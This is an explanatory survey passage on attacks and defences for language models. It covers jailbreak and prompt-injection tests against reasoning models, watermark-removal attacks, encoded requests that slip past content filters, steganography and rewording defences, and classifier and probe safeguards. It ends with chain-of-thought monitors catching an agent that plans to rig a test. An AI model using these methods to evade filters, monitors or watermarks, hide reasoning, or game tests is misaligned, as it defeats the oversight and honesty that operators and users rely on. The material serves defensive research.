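Attacks can still take a lot of compute when the slope is below 1, because the slope measures only how compute grows, and the attacker may start from a much higher level than the defender. A developer also runs a round of training once to protect every user, while the attackers in this experiment had to run a new search for each example. Real attackers can use less compute if one string of text works on many inputs, or if they share the strings that work.

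Howe and colleagues nevertheless think that defence may win in the long run, because the whole curve shifted in the defender's favour as models grew. Suppose a defender spends 100 times more on adversarial training. At a slope of one half, this makes attacks on the same model ten times as expensive. But if the defender also moves to a larger model on which attacks cost 20 times as much for the same training budget, the attacker's costs rise 200-fold. The slope for each model is still one half, yet the attacker's costs have now grown faster than the defender's training costs. (These figures are invented too.)

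The comparison leaves out the cost of building the larger model. A leading developer would pay for that anyway to get a more capable product. A small company that needs a cheap, fast model may not be able to use a larger one, so its system would stay on one of the less favourable curves. The forecast also assumes that the shift continues well beyond 14 billion parameters and carries over from tasks such as spam detection to refusing dangerous requests.

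In these experiments, more computing steadily raised the attack success rate against models with or without adversarial training. Adversarial training made attacks slower and more expensive, so it is friction by the definitions used here. Cheaper computing would weaken this defence even if attackers learned nothing new.

### Letting the target reason for longer

A defender can also use more computing power on each answer. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they respond, and the user or developer can ask them to reason for longer. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning made the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models harder to attack. They used no adversarial training and generally did not warn the models about the attacks.

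They chose this approach because larger models had brought limited gains in robustness, if any. They cite one earlier comparison in which models trained with more computing power did worse on jailbreak tests. That result is hard to reconcile with a rule that more capable targets resist better, and is another reason to treat ability and safety training as separate influences.

Many of the tests had a clear right answer. In one group, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. In another test, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED". The attacker's success rate rose with more effort but fell as the model reasoned for longer, in many of these tests towards zero.

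Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They tried to make it break its rules on erotic, illegal, extremist and self-harm content, and continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tested each level with the 80 successful prompts found at the other four.

| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
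|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of the other levels' prompts that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level of reasoning took about twice as many attempts as the lowest. The testers still reached 20 successful prompts at every level, so longer reasoning slowed them down but didn't stop them. With so few successes per level, the small differences among the middle levels may be chance. The extra attempts are a real burden for a person, but they matter much less to an attacker who has a model make them.

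Longer reasoning helped little when the rules were unclear. Zaremba and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful requests to sound innocent, for instance as requests for general educational information. These rewrites succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between their scoring and the target's rules, since a reply could be useful for the original harmful purpose without breaking any rule. An attacker who gets useful information this way has still succeeded, and making the target more capable does not help if its rules permit the answer.

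An attacker can also try to shorten the reasoning. The researchers found a prompt that made the models think less, which raised the success rate of another attack. The prompt worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview, though they warn that other prompts might fool o1-preview too. A defence based on long reasoning therefore needs some protection against attempts to shorten it.

In some of the arithmetic tests, a little more reasoning at first made attacks *more* successful. The attacker wanted the model to multiply the correct answer by seven, which meant solving the problem and then doing another step. With very little reasoning, the model could not do this, so the attack failed, just as an attack written in cipher fails against a model that cannot read it. As reasoning increased, the model first became able to follow the attacker's instructions and only later became good at ignoring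 them. A defender who tests only a weak version of a system could easily mistake the early inability for real resistance.

Zaremba and colleagues point out that many defences make a model worse at ordinary work, while longer reasoning generally makes it better. But longer reasoning also makes every answer slower and more expensive for the model's owner, on honest requests as well as attacks.

### GPT-6 Astra

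OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sessions. The company attributes the improvement to new training methods aimed at robustness and does not present it as a by-product of greater general ability.

OpenAI bases the claim on its own offline tests and on jailbreak testing by people inside and outside the company. It checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked, which shows that old gaps are closed but gives little evidence about new ones. It also attacked Astra with its latest automated attackers. This test is more informative if the attacker's ability relative to the target's matters, because an old attacker would probably have failed against a stronger target anyway.

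The overview gives no success rates, so readers cannot tell from it how much harder Astra is to attack. It is also a developer's account of its own product. Still, it shows that a leading developer can raise general ability and, by its own measurements, resistance to jailbreaks in the same release, which counts against the strongest version of premise 4. However, the overview compares two targets, and attackers will keep improving while Astra stays in service.

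OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This measure depends partly on information about the user, so an attacker who becomes more persuasive does not automatically get past it. He may have to avoid being flagged or find another account.

Not every defence improved with the new model. The same overview reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

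## Removing watermarks from text: a proof and its test

Experiments in which models attack models show how success changes with ability, but only for the models tested. For text watermarks, researchers have proved that an attacker with two particular abilities can always remove the mark. They also argue that both abilities will become easier to obtain as models improve.

### How a text watermark works

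A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a random number determines which of the likely ones it writes. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue equally well with "overcast" or "grey". With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices in a text match the key more often than they would by chance.

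In a well-known scheme called KGW, the key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into a green and a red list, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. An unmarked text of *T* tokens then has about *T*/2 green ones, and the detector measures how far the actual number *G* exceeds this:

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T* / 2)

A 200-token text with 144 green tokens scores about 6.2, which unmarked text would almost never reach by chance. With 112 green tokens, it would score 1.7, which about one in 22 unmarked texts would reach.

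The owner has to choose the score above which a text counts as marked. A low threshold catches more marked texts but also wrongly flags more honest writers. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, a university that checks 1,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about ten. Owners therefore need high thresholds, which help attackers, because an attacker only has to push the score below the threshold, not to zero.

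### Weak and strong watermarks

A weak watermark adds friction. It survives copying and pasting, but only certain specified edits, such as the replacement of a limited number of words. A strong watermark would be a hard barrier, because it would survive anything an attacker with realistic computing power could do without making the text clearly worse. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) drew this distinction and proved that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions.

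In the proof, an attack can succeed without preserving the meaning of the text. For example, a student who wants to hide a model's help needs only an unmarked essay that would get the same grade, even if it says something different.

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem makes two assumptions about the attacker:

1. The attacker can judge quality, meaning that they can tell whether a changed text answers the prompt as well as the original did.
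2. The attacker can make small random changes that often enough preserve quality, and a long series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

The attack is a random walk. The attacker makes a small change to the text, keeps it if the text is still as good, undoes it if not, and repeats. After enough steps the walk "mixes", meaning that the current text no longer depends on the starting text, just as the order of a well-shuffled pack of cards no longer depends on its original order.

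The proof works because neither the set of good answers nor the attacker's random changes depend on the secret key. Once the walk has mixed, the final text doesn't depend on the key either, so the detector flags it no more often than it flags text by people who never used the model. If the false positive rate is 1%, the attacker succeeds about 99% of the time. No one without the key could do better, and the attacker doesn't need to know which scheme the owner uses.

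That figure requires the second assumption to hold for nearly all the texts the model might produce. Zhang and colleagues also give a simpler version, which requires the assumption to hold only for texts of at least median quality and so guarantees about half the success rate. With a false positive rate of 10%, for example, the guaranteed success rate is about 45%.

The second assumption fails for some prompts. If a mathematical problem has one correct answer in one permitted format, any change to the answer lowers its quality. But such an answer cannot carry a watermark either, because the model has no free choices in which to place one. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the assumption to hold wherever watermarking works. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) proves a similar result for one family of watermarks in program code.

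Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack on short news articles written by Meta's Llama 2 and watermarked using one of three schemes. A weaker model proposed the changes. It could not have written equally good articles by itself, since GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked article in all 40 comparisons with the weaker model's own writing.

| Scheme | Average detection score before | After | GPT-4's preference, from −1 (original) to +1 (edited) |
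|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

All three averages ended below 1.645, the score that about 5% of unmarked texts exceed. The KGW average is so close to this threshold that some individual texts probably stayed above it, though most of those would have fallen below the stricter thresholds that owners need. The researchers had chosen the number of steps to bring the averages to this level and expected longer walks to lower them further. Their measure of quality is lenient because it counts only GPT-4's strong preferences, so an edited text that GPT-4 found slightly worse was scored as a tie.

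### Why better models might favour the attacker

The theorem assumes an attacker who already has the two abilities, and it does not address progress in AI. Zhang and colleagues argue separately, "without formal proof", that attackers will gain these abilities. They think checking a text is easier than writing one, so a model that can write a good essay should also be able to recognise one. Better models would then be better at judging texts and at suggesting changes. They expect this to help attackers more than better marking and detection will help defenders.

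They illustrate the point with a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt has a million good answers. The attacker adds an arbitrary condition that only one text in a million meets, for instance that a number calculated from its letters must fall within a narrow range. On average, one good answer remains. If exactly one remains, a model that follows the instruction has to give it, so the model can't embed a watermark by choosing among answers. If none or several remain, the attacker changes the condition and tries again.

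This attacker doesn't need to be good at rewriting text. The watermark fails because the target model has become better at following exact instructions, much as a filter can fail because the target model has become able to read a cipher.

Zhang and colleagues stress that their real attack doesn't work this way, and that the models of November 2023 couldn't do even simple calculations of this kind. More capable models may still fail. A text with only 100 places where two words would do equally well has 2^100 versions. If the condition behaves like a random one, the model would have to search through them for a version that meets it, as in a search for an encryption key. The trick would need a condition simple enough for the model to plan its text around.

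Watermarks may also weaken as models improve, even when nobody attacks them, if larger models' word choices are generally more predictable. Anthropic explains that its watermark has nothing to act on where only one word is right, as after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", and that program code generally carries less of it than other text. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) found that small and medium-sized models produced stronger watermark signals than large ones because their word choices were less predictable.

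### The Sandcastles experiments

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether the theorem's assumptions hold in practice. They used a larger Llama model to write 270 texts with three watermarking schemes, KGW, SIR and Adaptive. They then attacked the texts with seven editing methods, ranging from replacing single words to rewording the whole document.

The time a walk needs to mix grows roughly with 1 / (1 − *g*), where *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how slowly the influence of the starting point fades. This factor is 10 if *g* is 0.9, but 10,000 if *g* is 0.9999. Nobody can calculate *g* for real texts because there are too many possible texts, so the researchers tested directly whether the starting point could still be identified. They took two answers to the same prompt, edited one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked a model which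 of the two the result came from. If the walk had mixed completely, the model would have had to guess. The first model failed to settle 53 of 4,555 tests, and two further models identified the origin correctly in all 53.

The watermarks may still have been removed even though the walks had clearly not mixed, because mixing is sufficient for removal but not necessary. An edited essay can lose most of the word choices that carried the signal and still be easy to trace to the original, because it keeps the same topic, argument and order of points. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports that after a model had paraphrased watermarked texts once, the detector found the watermark in only 34.9% of texts from one source model and 57.0% from another. The paraphrases were still far closer to their originals than a second answer to the same prompt would be, with a similarity score of 0.63 against 0.13.

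Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the other assumption by collecting human judgments on 795 edited texts and comparing them with the verdicts of automatic judges. The best judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 77.4%. This score combines the share of a judge's approvals that are correct with the share of good texts it approves. Errors add up because the attacker relies on the judge at every step. A judge that accepts a damaging change once in 50 steps would let through about three in a walk of 150 steps.

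The best judge was too expensive for walks of this length, so the attacks used a cheaper one with an F1 score of 69.8%. They removed the watermark in 26.1% of cases on average. Ten volunteers then compared samples of the successfully attacked texts with the originals and found about 60% of the attacked samples worse. Counting only removals that preserved quality reduced the average success rate to 10.5%.

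| Scheme | Most successful editing method | Removed | Removed with quality preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | whole document | 45.2% | 18.1% |
| SIR | sentence by sentence | 74.7% | 48.6% |
| KGW | short phrases | 32.4% | 22.7% |
| All schemes | average of all seven methods | 26.1% | 10.5% |

The average includes methods that almost never worked, which a sensible attacker would avoid. With the best method for each scheme, the success rate averages about 30%. This figure is rough because the volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination. An attacker who didn't know which scheme they faced might also fail to choose the best method.

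Unlike attackers on CAPTCHAs, attackers on watermarks aren't told whether they have succeeded. In the Sandcastles experiments, an attacker who could see the detection score and stop at its lowest point would have removed 36.4% of the watermarks before quality review, instead of 26.1%. *OpenMarkX* (2025) gave an attacker each scheme's private detection information while a model rewrote the texts, and the detectors then found at most 3% of the marks. Access to a detector therefore helps attackers. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company limits its detector to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers, but plans to widen access.

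### What the reply leaves standing

Harel-Canada and colleagues dispute whether the proof's assumptions held for the models of 2024 and early 2025, but they do not claim an error in the proof itself. Some of their reasons for doubting the assumptions may stay valid longer than others.

One lasting reason could be that good texts form separate clusters. *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* might both be good answers to a request for a story, but most texts halfway between them would be a muddle, so a walk that accepts only good texts might never get from one to the other. Larger changes could skip the muddled texts, however, and an attacker who only wants to remove the watermark doesn't need to turn one story into the other.

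The weakness of automatic judges is more likely to be temporary. Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that models may find checking harder than writing because they learn mostly from finished texts and see few drafts with criticism attached. But they acknowledge that cheap reasoning models could make judges accurate enough for the attack. Speed was another obstacle. One method of rewording whole documents took 213 seconds per step, or almost six hours for 100 steps. Cheaper and faster models make this less of an obstacle.

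They also point out that an attacker as capable as the watermarked model could write a new text instead of removing the watermark, so removal is useful only to someone whose own model is weaker. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) describes such an attacker, who uses a weaker model to reword the stronger model's answer.

Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and whoever runs an open model controls how it picks words, so they can leave out the watermark. Someone who wants a passable school essay or a fake product review may therefore have no watermark to remove. The outcome depends on the attacker's absolute ability, meaning whether the open model is good enough for the task, so improving closed models doesn't help the defender.

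### Tests with newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Sandcastles experiments with 2026 models. Most newer tests use paraphrasing, in which a model rewords the whole text. This is much faster than a random walk and can work better. In *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (2024), paraphrases by ordinary models evaded detection in 61.8% to 86.1% of cases, and those by models trained for the purpose did so in over 94%. The 10.5% from the random walks was therefore never an upper limit on what attackers could do. The trained models had 7 billion parameters and evaded watermarks in text from a model with 13 billion, so targeted training made up for smaller size, as it did with CAPTCHAs.

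*AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) used a recent model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, to paraphrase watermarked texts in English and Chinese. It tested schemes including SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Anthropic uses as the basis for its own watermark. The table compares the English results with those of two other tests, all at a false positive rate of about 1%.

| Test | Paraphrasing model | Marked texts still detected |
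|---|---|---|
| *WoE Wrote It?* | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.9% and 57.0% |
| *OpenMarkX* | Qwen3.5-9B, once | 25% and 32% |
| *OpenMarkX* | Qwen3.5-9B, three times | 12% and 17% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, SynthID | DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 68% and 71% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, best new scheme | DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 82% and 83% |

These results don't show whether better models remove more watermarks. The marks survived best against DeepSeek-V4 Flash, whereas in an earlier study a single paraphrase by ChatGPT brought detection below 30% for all ten schemes tested, according to *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026). But the tests used different watermarks, text lengths and instructions. Measuring any effect of ability would require attacking the same marked texts with increasingly capable models.

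The highest and lowest removal rates need the most careful interpretation. Tamim and Khan used a very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to remove 199 of the 200 marks that detectors had found. But those detectors had missed 70–83% of marked texts before anyone edited them, so the marks were already faint. In *Vaporizer* (2026), a paraphrasing program called Pegasus removed SynthID's mark in only 14% of cases.

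Defenders have gained from better models too. Gloaguen and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to invent more than 50 watermarking schemes, with each run costing between $14 and $436. After paraphrasing, detection on English texts from one model was 82% with ConcordMark, the most robust of these schemes, and 71% with SynthID. On Chinese texts, the rates were 77% and 53% respectively. Better detectors also help. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports 64% detection after eight successive paraphrases, compared with 24% for an ordinary detector.

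This is limited evidence against the forecast that progress mainly helps attackers. Gloaguen and colleagues didn't test attackers who study a watermark to defeat it, and the theorem applies to ConcordMark as much as to any other scheme. *RMCW* (2026) presents another new watermark. The detector still found it in 98.9% of texts after part of the text had been cut off, but strong paraphrasing remained difficult for every method in that comparison.

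Length also helps the defender when a paraphrase leaves some of the signal behind. If 56% of tokens are still green when chance would give 50%, a text of 200 tokens scores only 1.7, but one of 1,600 tokens scores 4.8. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) tested this with 14 graduate students, who competed for prizes by rewording marked texts. They removed more of the signal than the machine paraphrasers of the time did, but the detector still found the mark once it had 400 to 800 tokens. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the signal also recovered in longer texts after GPT-5-mini paraphrased them. A spammer who writes short posts would avoid this problem, as would an attacker whose edits remove the whole signal. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the score after the random walk levelled off as texts grew longer.

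Anthropic began adding watermarks to Claude's text in 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. It acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes the mark, but adds that the result is arguably no longer AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person rewrote the text, but not if another model did. The watermark can still identify text that people copy without trying to hide its source. For example, a developer can use it to keep one model's output out of the next model's training data. This use depends on people having no reason to remove the mark, so it doesn't weaken as attackers become more capable.

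## Encoding: messages that a filter cannot read

Encoding means putting a message into a form that the intended reader can understand but the filter cannot. Like paraphrasing, it exploits the difference between wording and meaning, but it targets content filters. A content filter inspects the form of a text, while the model acts on its meaning. If the model can read more forms than the filter can, an attacker can get a request past the filter by encoding it in a form that only the model can read.

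### What the filter and the model can each read

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure the gap between what two readers can get from the same message. It defines usable information as how much the message improves a reader's decisions, given what that reader can decode. A letter in French contains no usable information for someone who reads only English. The gap is one reader's usable information minus the other's.

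The measure was designed to detect hidden messages between models, so it takes two equally able readers, only one of whom knows the code, and subtracts the other reader's performance from that reader's. The same subtraction works for a model and the filter in front of it. Suppose a request concerns one of four topics, so a reader who learns nothing from the message guesses the right topic 25% of the time.

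| Message (invented figures) | Model names the topic | Filter names the topic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| In code, weak model | 25% | 25% | 0 points |
| In code, better model | 95% | 25% | 70 points |
| In code, better model and better filter | 95% | 85% | 10 points |

The second and third rows have the same filter, which is useless against coded requests in both. But those requests do no harm until the owner installs a better model.

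The protection that comes from a model's incompetence usually fades gradually. An attacker also needs a useful answer, and if a second filter checks the answers, the model has to write in a disguised form as well as read one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this harms a model's work. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of the questions right on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Under two attacks that disguised requests and answers, it got 32.3% and 49%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second.

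An attacker who wanted a long technical procedure would therefore have received many wrong steps. Cunningham and colleagues still see a danger, because the difference between the two results suggests that attackers can find disguises that do less damage to the answers. They tested only one model this way, so the figures do not show whether more capable models lose less accuracy.

### How well models decipher

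Researchers can use harmless messages to measure how well a model deciphers encoded text. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,358 problems, made by encrypting each of 262 made-up texts, such as passport details and financial records, by nine methods. A model saw three pairs of original and encrypted text, and had to work out the rule and decipher a new text. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the original exactly.

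The table shows seven results from the paper and one, for Qwen3-32B, that the *CipherBank* results page added later.

| Model | Version or release | Average over nine methods | Best single method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | July 2024 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 8.8% | 38.2% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 20.1% | 68.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 45.1% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 6.4% | 26.5% |
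| o1 | December 2024 | 40.6% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 25.9% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 9.3% | 43.5% |

The scores differ far more between models than between release dates, and GPT-4o got slightly worse from one version to the next. Models trained to reason at length mostly did better, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary chat model, scored highest. A defender could not have told from a model's release date alone whether it would understand a simple code.

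The last column matters more to a defender than the average, because attackers choose the encoding method. The scores also understate how well a model can understand an attacker's messages, because the attacker can explain the rule and a message with one wrong letter is usually still clear. But the test covers only reading, and no model got more than 8% right on the hardest method.

*CryptanalysisBench* (2026) is a harder test. It asks models to break cryptographic designs rather than decipher a text from examples, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. On the first tier of tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 succeeded on 65.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 73.5%, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 75.5%, and Claude Mythos 5 on 85.7%. A success meant a working attack in at least one of two runs. On the full-strength versions in the second tier, the same models succeeded on only 4.4% to 8.9%.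 The closed models led GLM-5.2 by a small margin on the first tier, which suggests that restricting access would not keep this kind of skill from attackers for long.

Measuring models repeatedly would help, because a model's performance can change after release. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs a cheap set of tests on leading models every day, including one on decoding ciphers. Over two weeks in August 2026, overall accuracy varied enough from day to day to change the models' ranking.

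According to *Rashid* (2026), GPT-5.1 still could not undo an unexplained cipher when the language of the original text was also unknown. It usually guessed English, and its attempts were close to random. Such a cipher can protect a secret from the model, but it gives little protection against an attacker who wants the model to understand and can supply the missing explanation.

In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) attributes the success of encoded exchanges with the newest models to those models' greater ability, since the previous generation produced only gibberish. Premise 2 predicts this, although successive generations of models differ in more than ability.

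### Rewording as a defence

A filter can detect an obvious code because the message looks strange, but information can also be hidden in the word choices of an ordinary-looking text. One defence is to have another model reword the text before anyone uses it. Rewording destroys much of the hidden information, as it does a watermark, and the defender does not need to know the code or even whether there is one.

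Roger and Greenblatt (2023) tested this defence in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. A program hid a random string of bits in a model's answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded the answer, and a second program tried to recover the string. Rewording limited the hidden information to at most about 3 bits per kilobyte on average, but only when the rewording model could see the original question, and so drop anything irrelevant to it, and the researchers penalised answers that looked suspicious.

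At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 40-kilobyte text, or roughly 6,500 words, could carry 120 hidden bits. Computers normally store a letter in 8 bits, so this is enough for 15 letters, or perhaps a sentence if the sender compresses it well. A page of instructions would not fit, but a 128-bit encryption key would need only about 43 kilobytes of text. Whether this leak is small therefore depends on the secret. The calculation assumes that the bits add up over a long text, whereas most of the answers tested were about a kilobyte long.

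Rewording by GPT-3.5-Turbo kept nearly all the quality of GPT-4's solutions to mathematical problems, but it made answers to general requests measurably worse. It added only about 5% to the cost of running GPT-4 at October 2023 prices.

Roger and Greenblatt also wanted the rewording model to be too weak to read the hidden message, because a model that can read it might preserve it. But the model must understand the text well enough to change the wording without spoiling the content. In program code, for example, it may need to understand the whole program deeply to know whether two steps can safely be swapped. Roger and Greenblatt warned that this could become a problem if the best models moved far ahead of the best model still too weak to hide messages. The defence would then have to rely on a model that could no longer reword the text well.

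Their result showed a limit of the methods they had built, and later studies found hidden information that survived rewording better. Zhou and May (2026) report in *Conceptual Steganography* that some of it withstood a strong rewording model, across four model families and two kinds of reasoning task. A rewording model given the encoding strategy removed much of what was left, but the original defence was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

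*Despite Instructions* (2026) tested agents (models that act on their own) built on recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. One agent was supposed to keep a value confidential, and a second tried to recover it from the first agent's messages. Rewording the messages cut the second agent's success rate from 98.8% to 45%, but the rate was 75% to 87.5% when the agents had worked under rewording from the start. Rewording also changed facts in many of the messages, so the defence damaged honest communication too.

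These percentages show that a test with fixed messages can overstate how well rewording works against agents that have time to adapt. They cannot be converted into bits per kilobyte, so they do not show how far the 2023 limit has moved. Anwar and colleagues make a related point that a test that looks for hidden information by rewording a text and checking whether performance drops will miss any information that survives the rewording. Whether models hide their own reasoning in ordinary text is a separate question.

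### Filters that are language models

Developers have built filters from language models, which can read many of the same forms of text as the model they protect. The simplest response to encoded requests would be to block every message the filter cannot read, but this would also block honest users who write in uncommon languages or paste in technical data.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. The company wrote a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model used the list to produce thousands of example requests and answers. Other models translated the examples, reworded them and applied known jailbreaks to them. Anthropic then trained one filter on requests and another on answers. The second filter checks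 an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

Sharma and colleagues also trained the request filter to block attempts to agree on a code. If the filter detects the attempt, it does not have to decipher what follows.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all such questions. Anthropic's best estimate is that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody found a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

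That version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a product unusable. Anthropic trained a more practical version, with a different constitution that covered only chemical weapons, and tested it automatically on jailbreaks held back from training. It blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model's safety training alone. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The long human test was run on the earlier version, not the one with the low refusal rate.

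Later testing found that attackers could get past the two filters because they worked separately. Attackers wrote requests that looked harmless alone and led to answers that also looked harmless alone. Only someone who saw both could recognise the subject. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of an answer together with the request, so it has the context that the model had when it wrote the answer.

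They then made the system cheaper in two steps. The table counts "high-risk" attacks, which got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Per million attempts | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
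| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. If the separate filters added about 24% to the cost of running a model, as in the 2025 paper, the final system would add less than 1%. How much refusals fell depends on the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the separate filters in their own table refused only 0.073%. Some of the requests that the final system refuses may also really be harmful.

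There were too few successful attacks to rank the last three systems. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one or two high-risk attacks on average, so finding one does not show that the final system is stronger. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system, but they spent about 1,736 hours on it, far less than on the 2025 prototype. Paid testers also found no universal jailbreak that got fully detailed answers from the two-stage system. Experts outside the bounty programme did find one, with considerable effort and automated tools, so these filters make attacks harder but do not prevent them.

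Average refusal rates also don't show which users are wrongly refused most often. Sharma and colleagues found that wrong refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry. *CryptanalysisBench* could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because their safeguards blocked the research tasks. A stricter filter may block coded requests but also hinder people who work on cryptography.

### Whether a cheaper filter can keep up

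A filter has to check every exchange, so its owner wants it to be much smaller than the model it guards. But when Sharma and colleagues trained filters of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones generally caught more harmful requests at the same rate of false alarms. If a small filter stays the same while the model it guards improves, the model will likely be able to read more messages that the filter cannot.

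A filter has an easier job than the model it guards. It only has to recognise that an exchange is suspicious, while the model must understand the request and produce a good answer. The filter's owner can also train it for that one purpose, and targeted training made up for the small size of models in the attacks on CAPTCHAs and watermarks. The owner can also replace the filter with one built on a newer model. Anthropic's early exchange classifier came from Claude Haiku 3.5, and the final system uses Haiku 4.5, a small model from the same generation as the Claude Sonnet 4.5 it guards.

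The two-stage system saves money by reserving the better filter for doubtful cases. A small first filter checks every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a second filter that costs three times as much to run. If checking everything with the first filter costs 1 unit, the second adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, for a total of 1.3, compared with 3 for using the better filter on everything. The first filter can be allowed many false alarms, because each one only triggers a second check. But the better filter never sees exchanges that the first clears as harmless, so it can catch an encoded message only if the first filter flags the message as suspicious, even without being able to decode it.

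Cunningham and colleagues' final system deals with this by replacing the first filter with a linear probe. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned from examples and adds up the results to score the text for harmfulness. This takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

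A probe uses the target model's own activations, so unlike a separate filter, it does not have to decipher the message itself. If the target has decoded a request, its activations may reflect the meaning, whatever the form of the text. In principle, the probe could then detect more as the model became able to read more, and a better model would no longer automatically be able to read messages that the defence misses.

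The evidence for this is indirect. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, the probe did almost as well as the filter built from Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. But Cunningham and colleagues did not report results for coded messages separately, and the recorded attacks could not adapt to the probe. The probe also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. Developers have to train a new probe for each model, on examples that may not resemble the next attacker's code.

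Only someone who runs a model can read its activations. A company that rents a model from a developer has to rely on the developer's probe or pay for a separate filter, which it must keep upgrading as the model improves. Neither the probe nor the filter helps with an open-weight model, because an attacker can run the model without them.

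## Hidden reasoning: what models can do without showing it

Filters guard mainly against users who want harmful help. The attacker can also be the model itself, if it cheats on a task or does something its operators have forbidden. One of the main defences against this is a monitor, usually a second model, that reads the first model's chain of thought. If an agent cannot repair a program and writes that it will rig the test instead, the monitor can raise an alarm before anyone relies on the result.

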